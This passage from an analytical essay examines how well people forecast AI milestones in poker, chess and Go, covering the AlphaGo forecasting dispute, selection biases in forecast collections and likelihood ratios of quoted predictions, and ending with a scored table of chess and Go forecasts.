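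These odds still aren't comparable to Coulom's ten-year estimate of when a computer would win, because they concern only whether one particular program would win one particular match. A bettor who gave Libratus a 20% chance might have expected its successor to win the following year. Without an expected wait, we can't calculate a forecast ratio from the odds or use them to show that anyone thought computers would take a long time to win at poker.

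Libratus's win is also weak evidence that the bettors were wrong. If their odds were right, the program had a 20% chance of winning. If they habitually underrated poker programs and the true chance was 60%, its win was three times as likely. The result should therefore make a neutral observer somewhat more inclined to suspect a bias, but establishing one would require the odds from many such matches.

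Forecasts of when AI would win at poker are harder to find. The 2016 expert survey had a question on the game, but Sandholm's remarks about his own low expectations came after his programs had won. Dated public forecasts from before Libratus or Pluribus won may exist. Until someone produces them, poker adds little to the case from Go, and people who cite the two games together give poker too much weight.

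### What forecasters gave AlphaGo

Forecasts for the match against Lee Sedol are better recorded because people posted probabilities on forecasting sites before it began. In a 2021 online argument about how fast AI would progress, Yudkowsky said that superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in large forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning. He saw this as a case where even superforecasters had failed. He said that he had not disagreed with them at the time, had bet with them, and had changed his mind afterwards.

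A commenter found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning and Metaculus gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. The commenter thought this mattered because much of Yudkowsky's argument relied on AlphaGo having been a surprise, and he seemed to be misremembering the evidence for that. If the superforecasters had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, the episode was a reason to shift a little trust from him to them.

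Anyone who repeats the check has to note when each forecast was made. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98% on a question with 571 participants. But the question stayed open until 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won two games, so that figure is weak evidence of what people expected before the match.

Yudkowsky replied that neither site's figure was limited to superforecasters, whom he remembered being near 20%. He doubted he could have misremembered so badly, because he had bet his own money and advised others to do the same. He linked to a Good Judgment Open discussion in which a superforecaster puts AlphaGo's chances at 10%, then lowers them to 5%, and ranks this among the five he is most confident about of his roughly fifty open forecasts. So at least one superforecaster was much further off than Yudkowsky had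 said. But the same discussion mentions other people at 60% or more, and one forecaster's estimate can't establish what the group believed. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky might have had a subset in mind, and nobody in the exchange produced an average for superforecasters alone.

The superforecaster pointed out that Fan Hui was a far weaker player than Lee Sedol and had still won two informal games against AlphaGo. Chess programs had needed nine years to get from their first win over an International Master, a rank below grandmaster, to a win over Kasparov. Five months seemed to him much too short for a similar leap in Go. Another user asked why DeepMind would schedule the match for March and offer a million-dollar prize if it expected to lose. The superforecaster answered that he didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's actions.

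He should have, because DeepMind knew how strong its program had become since October, and its choice of date was one of the few public signs of what it knew. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's point that the best-informed team decides when a milestone falls. It also shows that an outsider could use the team's behavior as evidence, as the other user did.

Another participant in the 2021 exchange thought the dispute over Lee Sedol missed the larger surprise, the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. Adrian's Metaculus question, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), opened on 22 December 2015, after that match but before DeepMind announced the result. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast rose from 30% to 90% on the news. It did not reach 100% because users disagreed about whether the match was official enough to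 count. The participant put the starting point at about 20%.

Either way it was a large change. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, make the size clear:

at 20%: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

at 30%: 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

at 90%: 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

The news multiplied the odds by 36 if the forecast began at 20%, and by 21 if it began at 30%. The participant argued that this was enough for Yudkowsky's purposes, because a sudden advance in Go had surprised forecasters and it made little difference whether he remembered the right match.

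That is a fair defense of the claim that AlphaGo was a surprise. But the same numbers count against the claim that everyone expected a long wait. The question covered only 2016, so even people who thought a breakthrough was near had reason to give a low figure for that one year. Suppose they had considered every later year exactly as likely as 2016. Their chance of seeing a win would then have passed or approached one half quite soon:

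at 30% a year, within two years: 1 − 0.7² = 0.51

at 20% a year, within three years: 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

These users expected a wait of two or three years, not ten. They had advantages over Coulom, since by late 2015 Google and Facebook were both publicly known to be working on Go, and the question required a win over only a professional, not a champion. Still, a group of interested amateurs had forecast a much shorter wait than the one in the usual story.

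The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which another commenter brought up, better supports that story. Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year, and wrote that if this continued they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Coulom's forecast, also from 2014, gave a similar timeframe and was hedged too. Together, the two forecasts show that some people who had looked into the matter had this expectation, but not how common it was.

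Forecasters also erred in the other direction during the match. After AlphaGo had won the first two games, the community forecast on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance of winning at least one. He won the fourth. This error was about as minor as the one in the odds against Libratus, but people who cite the poker odds as evidence that forecasters underestimate machines rarely mention it.

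## How a list of true quotations can mislead

A list of forecasting errors can give a false picture of how forecasters err even if every quotation on it is accurate and the compiler favors neither side. The picture largely depends on when the compiler draws up the list, how long before the milestone each forecaster spoke, and which forecasts people wrote down or remembered.

### When forecasts fail

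Suppose that in year 0 five people forecast when the same milestone will arrive. They predict years 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, and it arrives in year 40.

| Predicted year | Status in year 30 | Status in year 40 | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | failed | too early | 0.25 |
| 20 | failed | too early | 0.5 |
| 40 | open | right | 1 |
| 80 | open | too late | 2 |
| 160 | open | too late | 4 |

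Measured as ratios, the too-early and too-late errors in this group balance exactly. But someone who lists the failed forecasts in year 30 will find only the two that were too early, and may conclude that experts always expect things too soon. The too-late forecasts are missing from the list because a forecast fails early only if its date passes without the milestone, while one that is too late can't fail until the milestone arrives, however unreasonable the forecast is.

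General AI has not clearly arrived, so every dated forecast of it that has failed was too early. This would be true even if most forecasts put its arrival far too late. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed 95 forecasts of human-level AI and counted 15 that had already failed, all of them too early. The other 80 were still open, and some may turn out to be too late.

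Failed forecasts are still useful evidence. If all five forecasters in the example had named dates before year 30, all five would have failed by then, and it would be reasonable to conclude that they tended to predict dates that were too early. The important measure is the share of a period's forecasts that have failed, and calculating it requires also collecting the ones that haven't.

The forecasters' confidence also matters. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar argument about warnings. In its example, a doctor says that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe, then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient takes each dose without harm. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor's warnings were sensible, because some dose had to be dangerous and nobody knew which.

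The essay also calculates how much trust such misses should cost. Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step, a rival theory gives none, and a reader starts with even odds between them. After three steps without a disaster, the reader's confidence in the first theory should be:

0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1) ≈ 48.5%

If the theory had given a 90% chance at each step, the same three misses would cut confidence in it to about 0.1%. So this argument works for someone who says every year that general AI might come soon, but much less well for Simon, whose chess forecast was unqualified. It also assumes that the event will happen eventually, which some skeptics about general AI would dispute.

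### The same bias in reverse

People who cite surprising successes have the opposite problem. Suppose forecasters expect five milestones in year 40, and these arrive in years 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. By year 30 only two have arrived, in a quarter and half of the forecast time. Anyone who lists the milestones reached so far will find that the experts predicted too late a date every time. The list omits the two slow milestones because they haven't happened yet.

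*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) makes a version of this argument. Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact chance that each would happen by its deadline. When he checked the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, they looked too low. An event that happens early settles its question at once, while the question about an event that hasn't happened stays open until the deadline, so events that happened are overrepresented among the questions settled by an early check.

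Lehmann found the same effect in real forecasts from Metaculus. By August 2024 the site had settled 2,018 yes-or-no questions, 35 of them before their deadlines. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 were only 1.7% of the sample, but including them made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts. The distortion in a list of game milestones could be much larger, because such a list usually contains only events that have happened.

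Lehmann's remedy is to count only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, even if this means discarding some with known outcomes. This works for a large set of independent events, but not for general AI, which is a single event. In year 30, the rule would keep the table's forecasts for years 10 and 20 and discard the other three, which produces the misleading list. For a single milestone that hasn't been reached, the compiler has to report the open forecasts next to the failed ones.

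### Room for error

A forecaster writing two years before a milestone can be at most two years too early but any number of years too late. A forecaster writing 40 years before it can be up to 40 years too early, and is too late only if they predict a wait of more than 40 years.

This matters most for constant-horizon forecasts, which name the same wait whenever the forecaster makes them. Suppose someone says "ten years" every year from year 0 until a milestone arrives in year 40:

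| Year of forecast | Actual wait in years | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 |
| 35 | 5 | 2 |
| 38 | 2 | 5 |

Of the 40 annual forecasts, 30 are too early, one is right and nine are too late, although the forecaster's habits never change. A skeptic can accurately quote this person's forecast from year 0, and someone who expects general AI soon can accurately quote the same person's forecast from year 38.

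The ratios at the two ends of the table are close to those for Simon's 1957 forecast and Coulom's 2014 forecast, both of which named ten years. The contrast between their errors therefore need not reflect a difference in outlook, though two forecasts by different people about different games don't show that either person had a fixed habit.

Nor is a constant horizon always foolish. Suppose a milestone depends on a discovery that has a 7% chance of coming in any given year. The chance that it comes within ten years is:

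1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

That figure stays the same each year until the discovery comes, so someone who believed this would be right to keep saying "about ten years."

Some evidence suggests that people make constant-horizon forecasts of general AI. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34 of the 95 forecasts, or 36%, put it 16 to 25 years away. One popular explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't embarrass the researcher before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive around the end of their own lives, but only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of that point. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, finds weak evidence of a cluster around 20 years and little evidence that a bias causes it. Repeated surveys are a better test because they can show whether the expected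 date moves later as the years pass.

### Who speaks and who is remembered

Armstrong and Sotala took their forecasts from a collection compiled for what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Muehlhauser later sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of the collection and found that about 70% came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, and a close-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s made 18. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 and mostly published on LessWrong, a discussion site MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that the collectors mainly found forecasts that were easy for them to find, and that people with contacts in machine learning might have compiled a fairly different set.

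Some forecasts never enter a collection. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor over whether a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. The MIRI collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a forecast but not Kapor's.

The same page describes a subtler case, in which ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. A collector who reads all ten books will record five dates, the middle one in the 2020s, although the midpoint of the ten opinions is 2050. This gap arises even though the writers hid nothing and the collector recorded every published forecast.

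To estimate such biases, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, since people have less need of a surprising opinion to answer a survey than to make a public statement. The survey medians were up to two decades later, and AI Impacts concluded that publication bias probably makes the median statement less than a decade too early. It calls the comparison rough and did not try to control for most other differences between the groups. Surveys can also be biased if people with certain views are more likely to respond. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this in their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

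The gap between kinds of experts is larger. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median researcher working on general AI expects it about two decades sooner than the median among other AI researchers. People presumably join that subfield partly because they think the goal is within reach. Researchers in it made 13 of the collection's 41 statements since 2000.

AI Impacts treats those two decades as a probable upper limit on the bias, because these researchers may also know more. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that the people who can best see the next generation of systems have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic. Adding 20 years to every forecast from this group would therefore probably overcorrect.

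Even after the statements in a collection have been chosen, someone has to interpret each one as a date. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, different interpretations change the median forecast from 2030 to 2033 or 2037, and the mean from 2040 to 2067.

Mistakes in classifying forecasts can produce an unsupported finding. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, because 21 of 62 "expert" forecasts and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones predicted AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, which included the option "expert authority." An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who relied on experts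 could count as an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were counted in both groups.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecasters' actual fields and found clear differences, although he warned that the data were very sparse. Researchers working on general AI predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years in 54% of their forecasts, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. Half of the forecasts from that last group were for more than 75 years. The original comparison is therefore not good evidence that the experts know no more than anyone else, though the correction doesn't show that they are right.

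Most of these biases favor short forecasts of general AI. Memory probably works the other way for games, because a sudden win sends reporters looking for people who said it wouldn't happen. If no program had yet beaten a Go champion, nobody would quote Piet Hut's "hundred years" as an error. Forecasts that came close to the right date for Go, such as those Brundage mentions, aren't very newsworthy. When a milestone fails to arrive, no single event prompts reporters to look for the people who expected it.

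### What a selected quotation is worth

The value of a quotation depends on how likely an advocate was to find one like it. A likelihood ratio makes this exact:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if view A is true / probability of the evidence if view B is true

Multiplying the odds on view A by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The same true report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the reporter chose what to include. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, considers a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though we don't know which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter chose those three flips before seeing any results, each one doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, so together they favor a heads coin by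 8 to 1 (2³). But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the evidence favors a tails coin by 16 to 1 (2⁷ / 2³).

Game forecasts work the same way. Suppose that 60% of experts' forecasts are too late if experts lean late, and 30% if they lean early. One forecast chosen at random that turns out to be too late has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 in favor of the view that experts lean late. An advocate who can search 20 independent forecasts for one that is too late will almost certainly find it under either view:

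(1 − 0.4²⁰) / (1 − 0.7²⁰) ≈ 1.001

Such a quotation is worth practically nothing as evidence of which way experts lean.

An inclusion rule can restore its force. This is a rule, fixed before counting, that says which forecasts enter a tally, such as every dated forecast in one journal over ten years. If the rule produces those 20 forecasts and 12 are too late, the ratio becomes:

(0.6 / 0.3)¹² × (0.4 / 0.7)⁸ ≈ 47

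If only six are too late, the ratio is about 0.025, which favors the view that experts lean early by 39 to 1. The advocate could have taken the same quotation from either set.

These figures assume that the forecasters reached their views independently, which Muehlhauser's three groups make hard to believe. If the 20 forecasts came from five circles of four people who always agreed with each other, 12 out of 20 would count as three out of five, and the ratio would fall from 47 to about 2.6. The figures also assume that the rule for choosing forecasts did not depend on how they turned out, but the rule behind Keenable's list of missed deadlines did.

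When there is no full tally, a quoted forecast is stronger evidence of bias if the advocate had fewer people to choose from. Suppose that 2% of informed people will say "a hundred years" about a milestone if their field has no bias, and that 20% will say it if the field is strongly biased toward late forecasts. With 100 people to choose from, an advocate has an 87% chance of finding such a forecast in the unbiased field and is nearly certain to find one in the biased field, which makes the find only about 1.15 times as likely if the field is biased. With five people, the chances are 10% and 67%, and the ratio is about 7. This is another reason to give Coulom's forecast more weight than Hut's, since very few people had written a leading Go program and a great many were fans of the game.

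A quotation can refute a universal claim even if it was selectively chosen. For example, Simon's talk is enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher ever expected a computer chess champion by 1967.

Two reviews of forecasts about AI in 2025 chose their forecasts differently and reached different conclusions. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata evaluated a convenience sample of 11 public forecasts and judged that eight had overestimated progress and one, her own, had underestimated it. She pointed out that people who make notable forecasts about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey with a fixed list of questions and found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the survey asked about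 scores on specific tests, while many of the public forecasts were about much grander events.

### Selection without dishonesty

A quotation's likelihood ratio depends on how it reached the reader, not on the motives of the person citing it. Someone who has never heard of Coulom's forecast can repeat Simon's in good faith, because the selection took place before the story reached them. Their list deserves the same discount as one from an advocate who left Coulom's forecast out on purpose.

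People also remember selectively without intending to. Armstrong, Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh note in *AI prediction case study 1* that people unconsciously revise their memories to seem to have been right. They recommend judging a forecast only by what the forecaster wrote at the time. This is a reason to be cautious about Sandholm's and Yudkowsky's later recollections of what they had expected, but not to doubt their honesty.

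It is dishonest to alter a quotation, or to present a handpicked list as representative while knowing that it isn't.

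## A fuller count of chess and Go forecasts

Computers have beaten the champions at both chess and Go, so forecasts that were too late can be scored as well as those that were too early. The count below includes any forecast that was recorded before the outcome and gave a date or a length of time for a program to reach a stated human standard at either game. It excludes Ken Thompson's chess forecast, which gave the year 2011, because the evidence for it is what he told an audience in 2012 about an event around 1980.

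### Two bets

In August 1968 David Levy, that year's Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a casual game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) told the story while machines were still losing to Levy.

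Levy told Newborn (2006), in *Oral History of David Levy*, that others joined the bet later. Papert wanted to bet on five years, but Levy said that would be unfair on Papert and gave him ten. Around 1974, with about four years left, Michie doubled his stake, bringing the total to £1,250. He also bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped develop. This count leaves out Papert's five-year offer for the same reason it leaves out Thompson's forecast. Papert's was too early and Thompson's too late, so leaving out both doesn't favor either side.

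Levy won in 1978 by beating a program called Chess 4.7 in Toronto, according to Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He eventually lost to Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* dates the match to 12 and 13 December 1989 and notes that he hadn't competed seriously for more than ten years. Thompson (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, records that he lost all four games. That was 21.3 years after the bet:

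10 / 21.3 ≈ 0.47

As with Simon's "within ten years," this ratio is a maximum. Levy had claimed only that the wait would be longer than ten years, which was true. The bet doesn't show how long he expected it to be, but his other statements do. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him from about 1973 as saying that an electronic world champion belonged only in a science fiction book. By 1979 he was "absolutely sure" that one would come. A skeptic who cites his winning bet and an opponent who cites his remark about science fiction would both be quoting him accurately from the same decade.

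The best-known bet on Go began with a survey. In 1997 Darren Cook, who researched computer Go, asked programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, a strong amateur rank. According to computer-go.info, John Tromp, an amateur one rank below that, thought the answers optimistic and said he would happily bet that he wouldn't be beaten in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook took the bet for $1,000. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go by four games to none in 2010, then lost a rematch to a stronger one, Zen, by three games to one in January 2012. Cook had expected the win within 14 years, and it took about 15:

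14 / 15 ≈ 0.93

Even that may overstate his error, because Zen had a 3-dan rating on a Go server by 2010 but its author kept it out of that year's match.

Levy and Tromp, the doubters, both won their bets, but McCarthy allowed less than half the time it actually took, while Cook missed by about a year. A list of who won would make these two errors look alike. The count should also include both sides of each bet. Listing McCarthy and Cook but not Levy and Tromp would repeat the mistake of the collection that recorded Kurzweil's side of a bet and not Kapor's.

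### Limits, conditions and "never"

An upper limit such as "within ten years" is wrong only if the milestone comes later, and a lower limit such as "not before 2000" is wrong only if it comes sooner. If the limit held, the forecast was correct, even if the forecaster privately expected a different date. Counting it as an error would penalize forecasters for allowing for uncertainty.

In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, members of the team behind the chess computer Deep Thought, expected its successor to beat Kasparov, "perhaps as soon as 1992." If 1992 were their expected date, the ratio would be about 0.3. But they gave 1992 as the earliest likely date, and a win in 1997 doesn't contradict that, so the forecast is left out of the count.

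Their reasoning shows how an extrapolation can go wrong. Looking one move further ahead for one player required examining about six times as many positions, and programs had gained about 200 rating points each time. The new machine was meant to be 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second:

log 1,000 / log 6 ≈ 3.9 extra moves

3.9 × 200 ≈ 770 points

Hsu and colleagues rounded this kind of gain to 800 points, which would put the machine 500 above Kasparov's best rating. Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was only about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought. By the same rule, it should have gained about 620 points and been about 300 ahead of Kasparov, but it beat him by a single point in six games. The machine was late and slower than planned, and the extra speed probably helped less against the very best players, though one short match is a rough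 measure of that.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Winter's *Chess and Computers* reprints a 1963 passage in which I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg said that, in the absence of "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain," humans would probably keep the chess championship "for centuries to come." That phrase fairly describes Deep Blue, so the condition failed and the forecast can't be scored. Without the condition, the forecast would be among the worst on record, with a ratio of about 6 even if "centuries" meant only two.

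The same applies to Nick Bostrom's 2014 estimate that Go programs might beat the champion in about a decade if they kept gaining one amateur rank a year. Programs improved faster than that. Brundage notes that Facebook's program gained two or three ranks in a few months shortly before AlphaGo's first win became public. AlphaGo jumped much further. Ignoring the condition would give a ratio of about 5.

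A forecast of "never" has no ratio, because the expected wait is infinite. Winter quotes the former world champion Vasily Smyslov, who argued in 1963 that a machine could no more surpass a man at chess than a mechanical composer could rival human imagination. Winter also quotes Kasparov from 1989: "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Levy's remark about science fiction belongs in the same group. Once a milestone has been reached, every forecast of "never" was too late, and no forecast can be as far off in the other direction, because the earliest anyone can expect something is immediately. Leaving these forecasts out of a tally because they have no ratio therefore makes the forecasters seem to have expected the milestone sooner than they did.

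### What chess experts expected around 1989

The best evidence of ordinary expert opinion on computer chess comes from the world computer championship at Edmonton in May 1989, where 43 computer scientists and strong players said when they thought a program would defeat the human champion. Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a discussion on an internet newsgroup, preserve a summary. The mean of the answers that gave a year was 2005, and the median was apparently 2000. With eight years to go until Deep Blue's win, the ratios are:

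mean: (2005 − 1989) / 8 = 2.0

median: (2000 − 1989) / 8 ≈ 1.4

At least one person, David Cahlander, answered "never," and the mean leaves him out. The number of others who did so is unclear, but a few would have mattered. Suppose there were five, and each had written 2100 instead, which is more hopeful than "never." The mean would have been:

(38 × 2005 + 5 × 2100) / 43 ≈ 2016

The ratio would rise from 2.0 to 3.4. A median handles the problem better because "never" can be ranked last without being given a number. A few very late dates also affect the median less, which is probably why it is five years earlier than the mean here.

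The named answers varied widely. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building Deep Thought, said 1994, and Levy said 2014. Three years earlier, Levy had extended the trend in programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and got 1994 for a machine of champion strength. That extrapolation was three years too early, and his later judgment was 17 years too late. In a 2016 HuffPost article, *The Games Computers Play*, Levy recalled having published a forecast of exactly 1997. If he meant the same extrapolation, he misremembered its forecast as the correct year. The 1993 summary is the safer source because it was written before anyone knew the answer.

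When Jay Whitley posted the Edmonton summary in March 1993, he asked readers for their own dates. Seven gave a date for a match or had a bet on one: early 1994, the end of 1995, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2010–2020 and 2020. An eighth, Paul Rubin, said "never" because he thought no champion would agree to a match once a champion had lost a game, not because he thought programs would be too weak. The median of all eight answers lies between 2003 and 2008, a ratio of about 3.1.

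Several readers had asked whether "defeat" meant a match or a single game. Don Wedding predicted 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. His first date was right, but his second was 23 years too late, because the match defeat came only 15 months after the first game defeat. Anyone who quoted only one of these forecasts could make him look either very accurate or badly wrong.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Cray Blitz, gave the most instructive answer. He had said 2000 at Edmonton but now thought 2010–2020 more likely, because he had spent two years on a problem he couldn't solve. The problem was to judge whether a pawn that had got past the enemy's pawns, but had no neighbors to protect it, would win the game or be lost. Hyatt could usually tell, but his program couldn't look far enough ahead, and he doubted that the general rules programmers used instead would defeat a player like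 Kasparov. The problem was real, but studying it made his forecast less accurate, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later.

Other forecasts from these years disagreed about how soon computers would beat top players. *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) reported in March that Hans Berliner, a leading chess programmer, expected computers to outplay the champion within four years. In January 1988, Kasparov had said "No way" when asked whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Hsu and colleagues recall that Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Kasparov beat Deep Thought in October 1989 and told the Los Angeles Times (*Beating the Computer at CHESS*) that he didn't think any computer could beat the world's best player before the end of the century.

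### Go forecasts before AlphaGo

Forecasts for Go are scarcer, but some were much better than the famous ones. On 20 August 1997, three weeks after The New York Times printed Piet Hut's "hundred years" forecast, *Computers and games* (Finney 1997) reported that an online betting game gave about a 60% chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. AlphaGo won in 2016. Finney took the 60% as a sign that bettors did not expect a computer champion soon. If they thought the chance was the same each year, it was about 4% a year, and the cumulative chance would have passed 50% after 17 years, in 2014. If they expected the yearly chance to rise, the cumulative chance would have passed 50% later, but still before 2020.

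In *Cracking Go*, Hsu (2007) wrote that a Go machine of champion strength could be built within ten years. One was built in less than nine, but Hsu was mostly wrong about the method, which he expected to be brute force, as in Deep Blue.

Brundage reports two more forecasts. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed, and Brundage thinks Yamashita might well have chosen a later date if he had repeated the extrapolation around 2015. In 2015, Michael Bowling told Brundage that superhuman Go would take at most five years. Bowling's forecast is weaker evidence because it appeared in print only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, though before its match against Lee Sedol.

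Levy did worse with Go than with his chess bet. In February 2016 he admitted that since 1994 he had been telling "anyone who would listen" that a program would reach champion level around 2035. He didn't see how programmers could teach a machine to judge positions when strong players could not explain why one was better than another. Counted from 1994, the ratio of his predicted wait to the actual wait is 41 / 22 ≈ 1.9. The ratio rose as he kept repeating the date, and by 2014 it was above 10.

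### The forecasts scored

This count measures chess forecasts against Deep Blue's match win in May 1997 and Go forecasts against AlphaGo's match win in March 2016, unless the forecaster specified a different standard. Where only the year is known, the ratio uses whole years. The two groups that answered a common question each count once, by their median, so that eight people on a newsgroup don't outweigh all the other forecasters.

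| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | | | | |
| Simon | Nov 1957 | champion within 10 years | May 1997 | ≤ 0.25 |
| Yuri Averbakh | Apr 1963 | machine can compete with grandmasters in about 35 years | Nov 1988 | 1.4 |
| McCarthy | Aug 1968 | program beats Levy within 10 years | Dec 1989 | ≤ 0.47 |
| Levy | Aug 1968 | no program beats him within 10 years | Dec 1989 | held |
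| Levy | 1986 | champion level in 1994, by extrapolation | 1997 | 0.73 |
| Kasparov | Jan 1988 | no computer beats a grandmaster before 2000 | Nov 1988 | ≥ 14 |
| Berliner | Mar 1989 | better than the champion within 4 years | May 1997 | ≤ 0.49 |
| Edmonton survey | May 1989 | beats the champion, median 2000 | 1997 | 1.4 |
| Kasparov | Nov 1989 | best player safe until the century ends | May 1997 | ≥ 1.3 |
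| Newsgroup readers | Mar 1993 | beats the champion, median 2003–2008 | 1997 | 3.1 |
| **Go** | | | | |
| Levy | from 1994 | champion level around 2035 | 2016 | ≥ 1.9 |
| Hut | Jul 1997 | perhaps 100 years | Mar 2016 | 5.4 |
| Betting game | Aug 1997 | 60% chance before 2020 | Mar 2016 | held |
| Cook | 1997 | program beats Tromp before 2011 | Jan 2012 | ≤ 0.93 |
| Tromp | 1997 | no program beats him before 2011 | Jan 2012 | held |
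| Hsu | Oct 2007 | champion level within 10 years | Mar 2016 | held |
| Yamashita | 2011 | superhuman in 4 years | 2016 | 0.8 |
| Coulom | May 2014 | maybe 10 years | Mar 2016 | 5.5 |
| Bowling | 2015 | superhuman in 5 years at most | Mar 2016 | held |

Averbakh, a Soviet grandmaster, was asked on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. His forecast of 35 years was for a machine that could compete with masters and even grandmasters, which came ten years sooner than he predicted. Someone who took the 35 years as a forecast for the championship could call it almost perfect, since it pointed to 1998.

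The 2012 show of hands is missing because nobody can recover a median from the recording.

### Three inclusion rules

The narrowest rule includes only famous quotations. Fame is a matter of judgment, but a reasonable list would include Simon, both sides of Levy's bet, Kasparov's "No way," Hut and Coulom. A wider rule includes every dated forecast in the table. The last rule includes only surveys and extrapolations: the two group medians, the betting game and the trends that Levy and Yamashita extended. The medians and ranges below cover only the forecasts that missed, and take limits at face value.

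| Forecasts counted | Too early | Too late | Held | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 2 (33%) | 3 (50%) | 1 | 5.4 | 0.25 to 14 |
| Every dated forecast | 6 (32%) | 8 (42%) | 5 | 1.4 | 0.25 to 14 |
| Surveys and extrapolations | 2 (40%) | 2 (40%) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.73 to 3.1 |
| *Every dated forecast, by game* | | | | | |
| Chess | 4 (40%) | 5 (50%) | 1 | 1.3 | 0.25 to 14 |
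| Go | 2 (22%) | 3 (33%) | 4 | 1.9 | 0.8 to 5.5 |
| *Every dated forecast, by decade* | | | | | |
| 1950s | 1 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | one forecast |
| 1960s | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 to 1.4 |
| 1980s | 2 (40%) | 3 (60%) | 0 | 1.3 | 0.49 to 14 |
| 1990s | 1 (17%) | 3 (50%) | 2 | 2.5 | 0.93 to 5.4 |
| 2000s | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| 2010s | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 1 | 3.1 | 0.8 to 5.5 |

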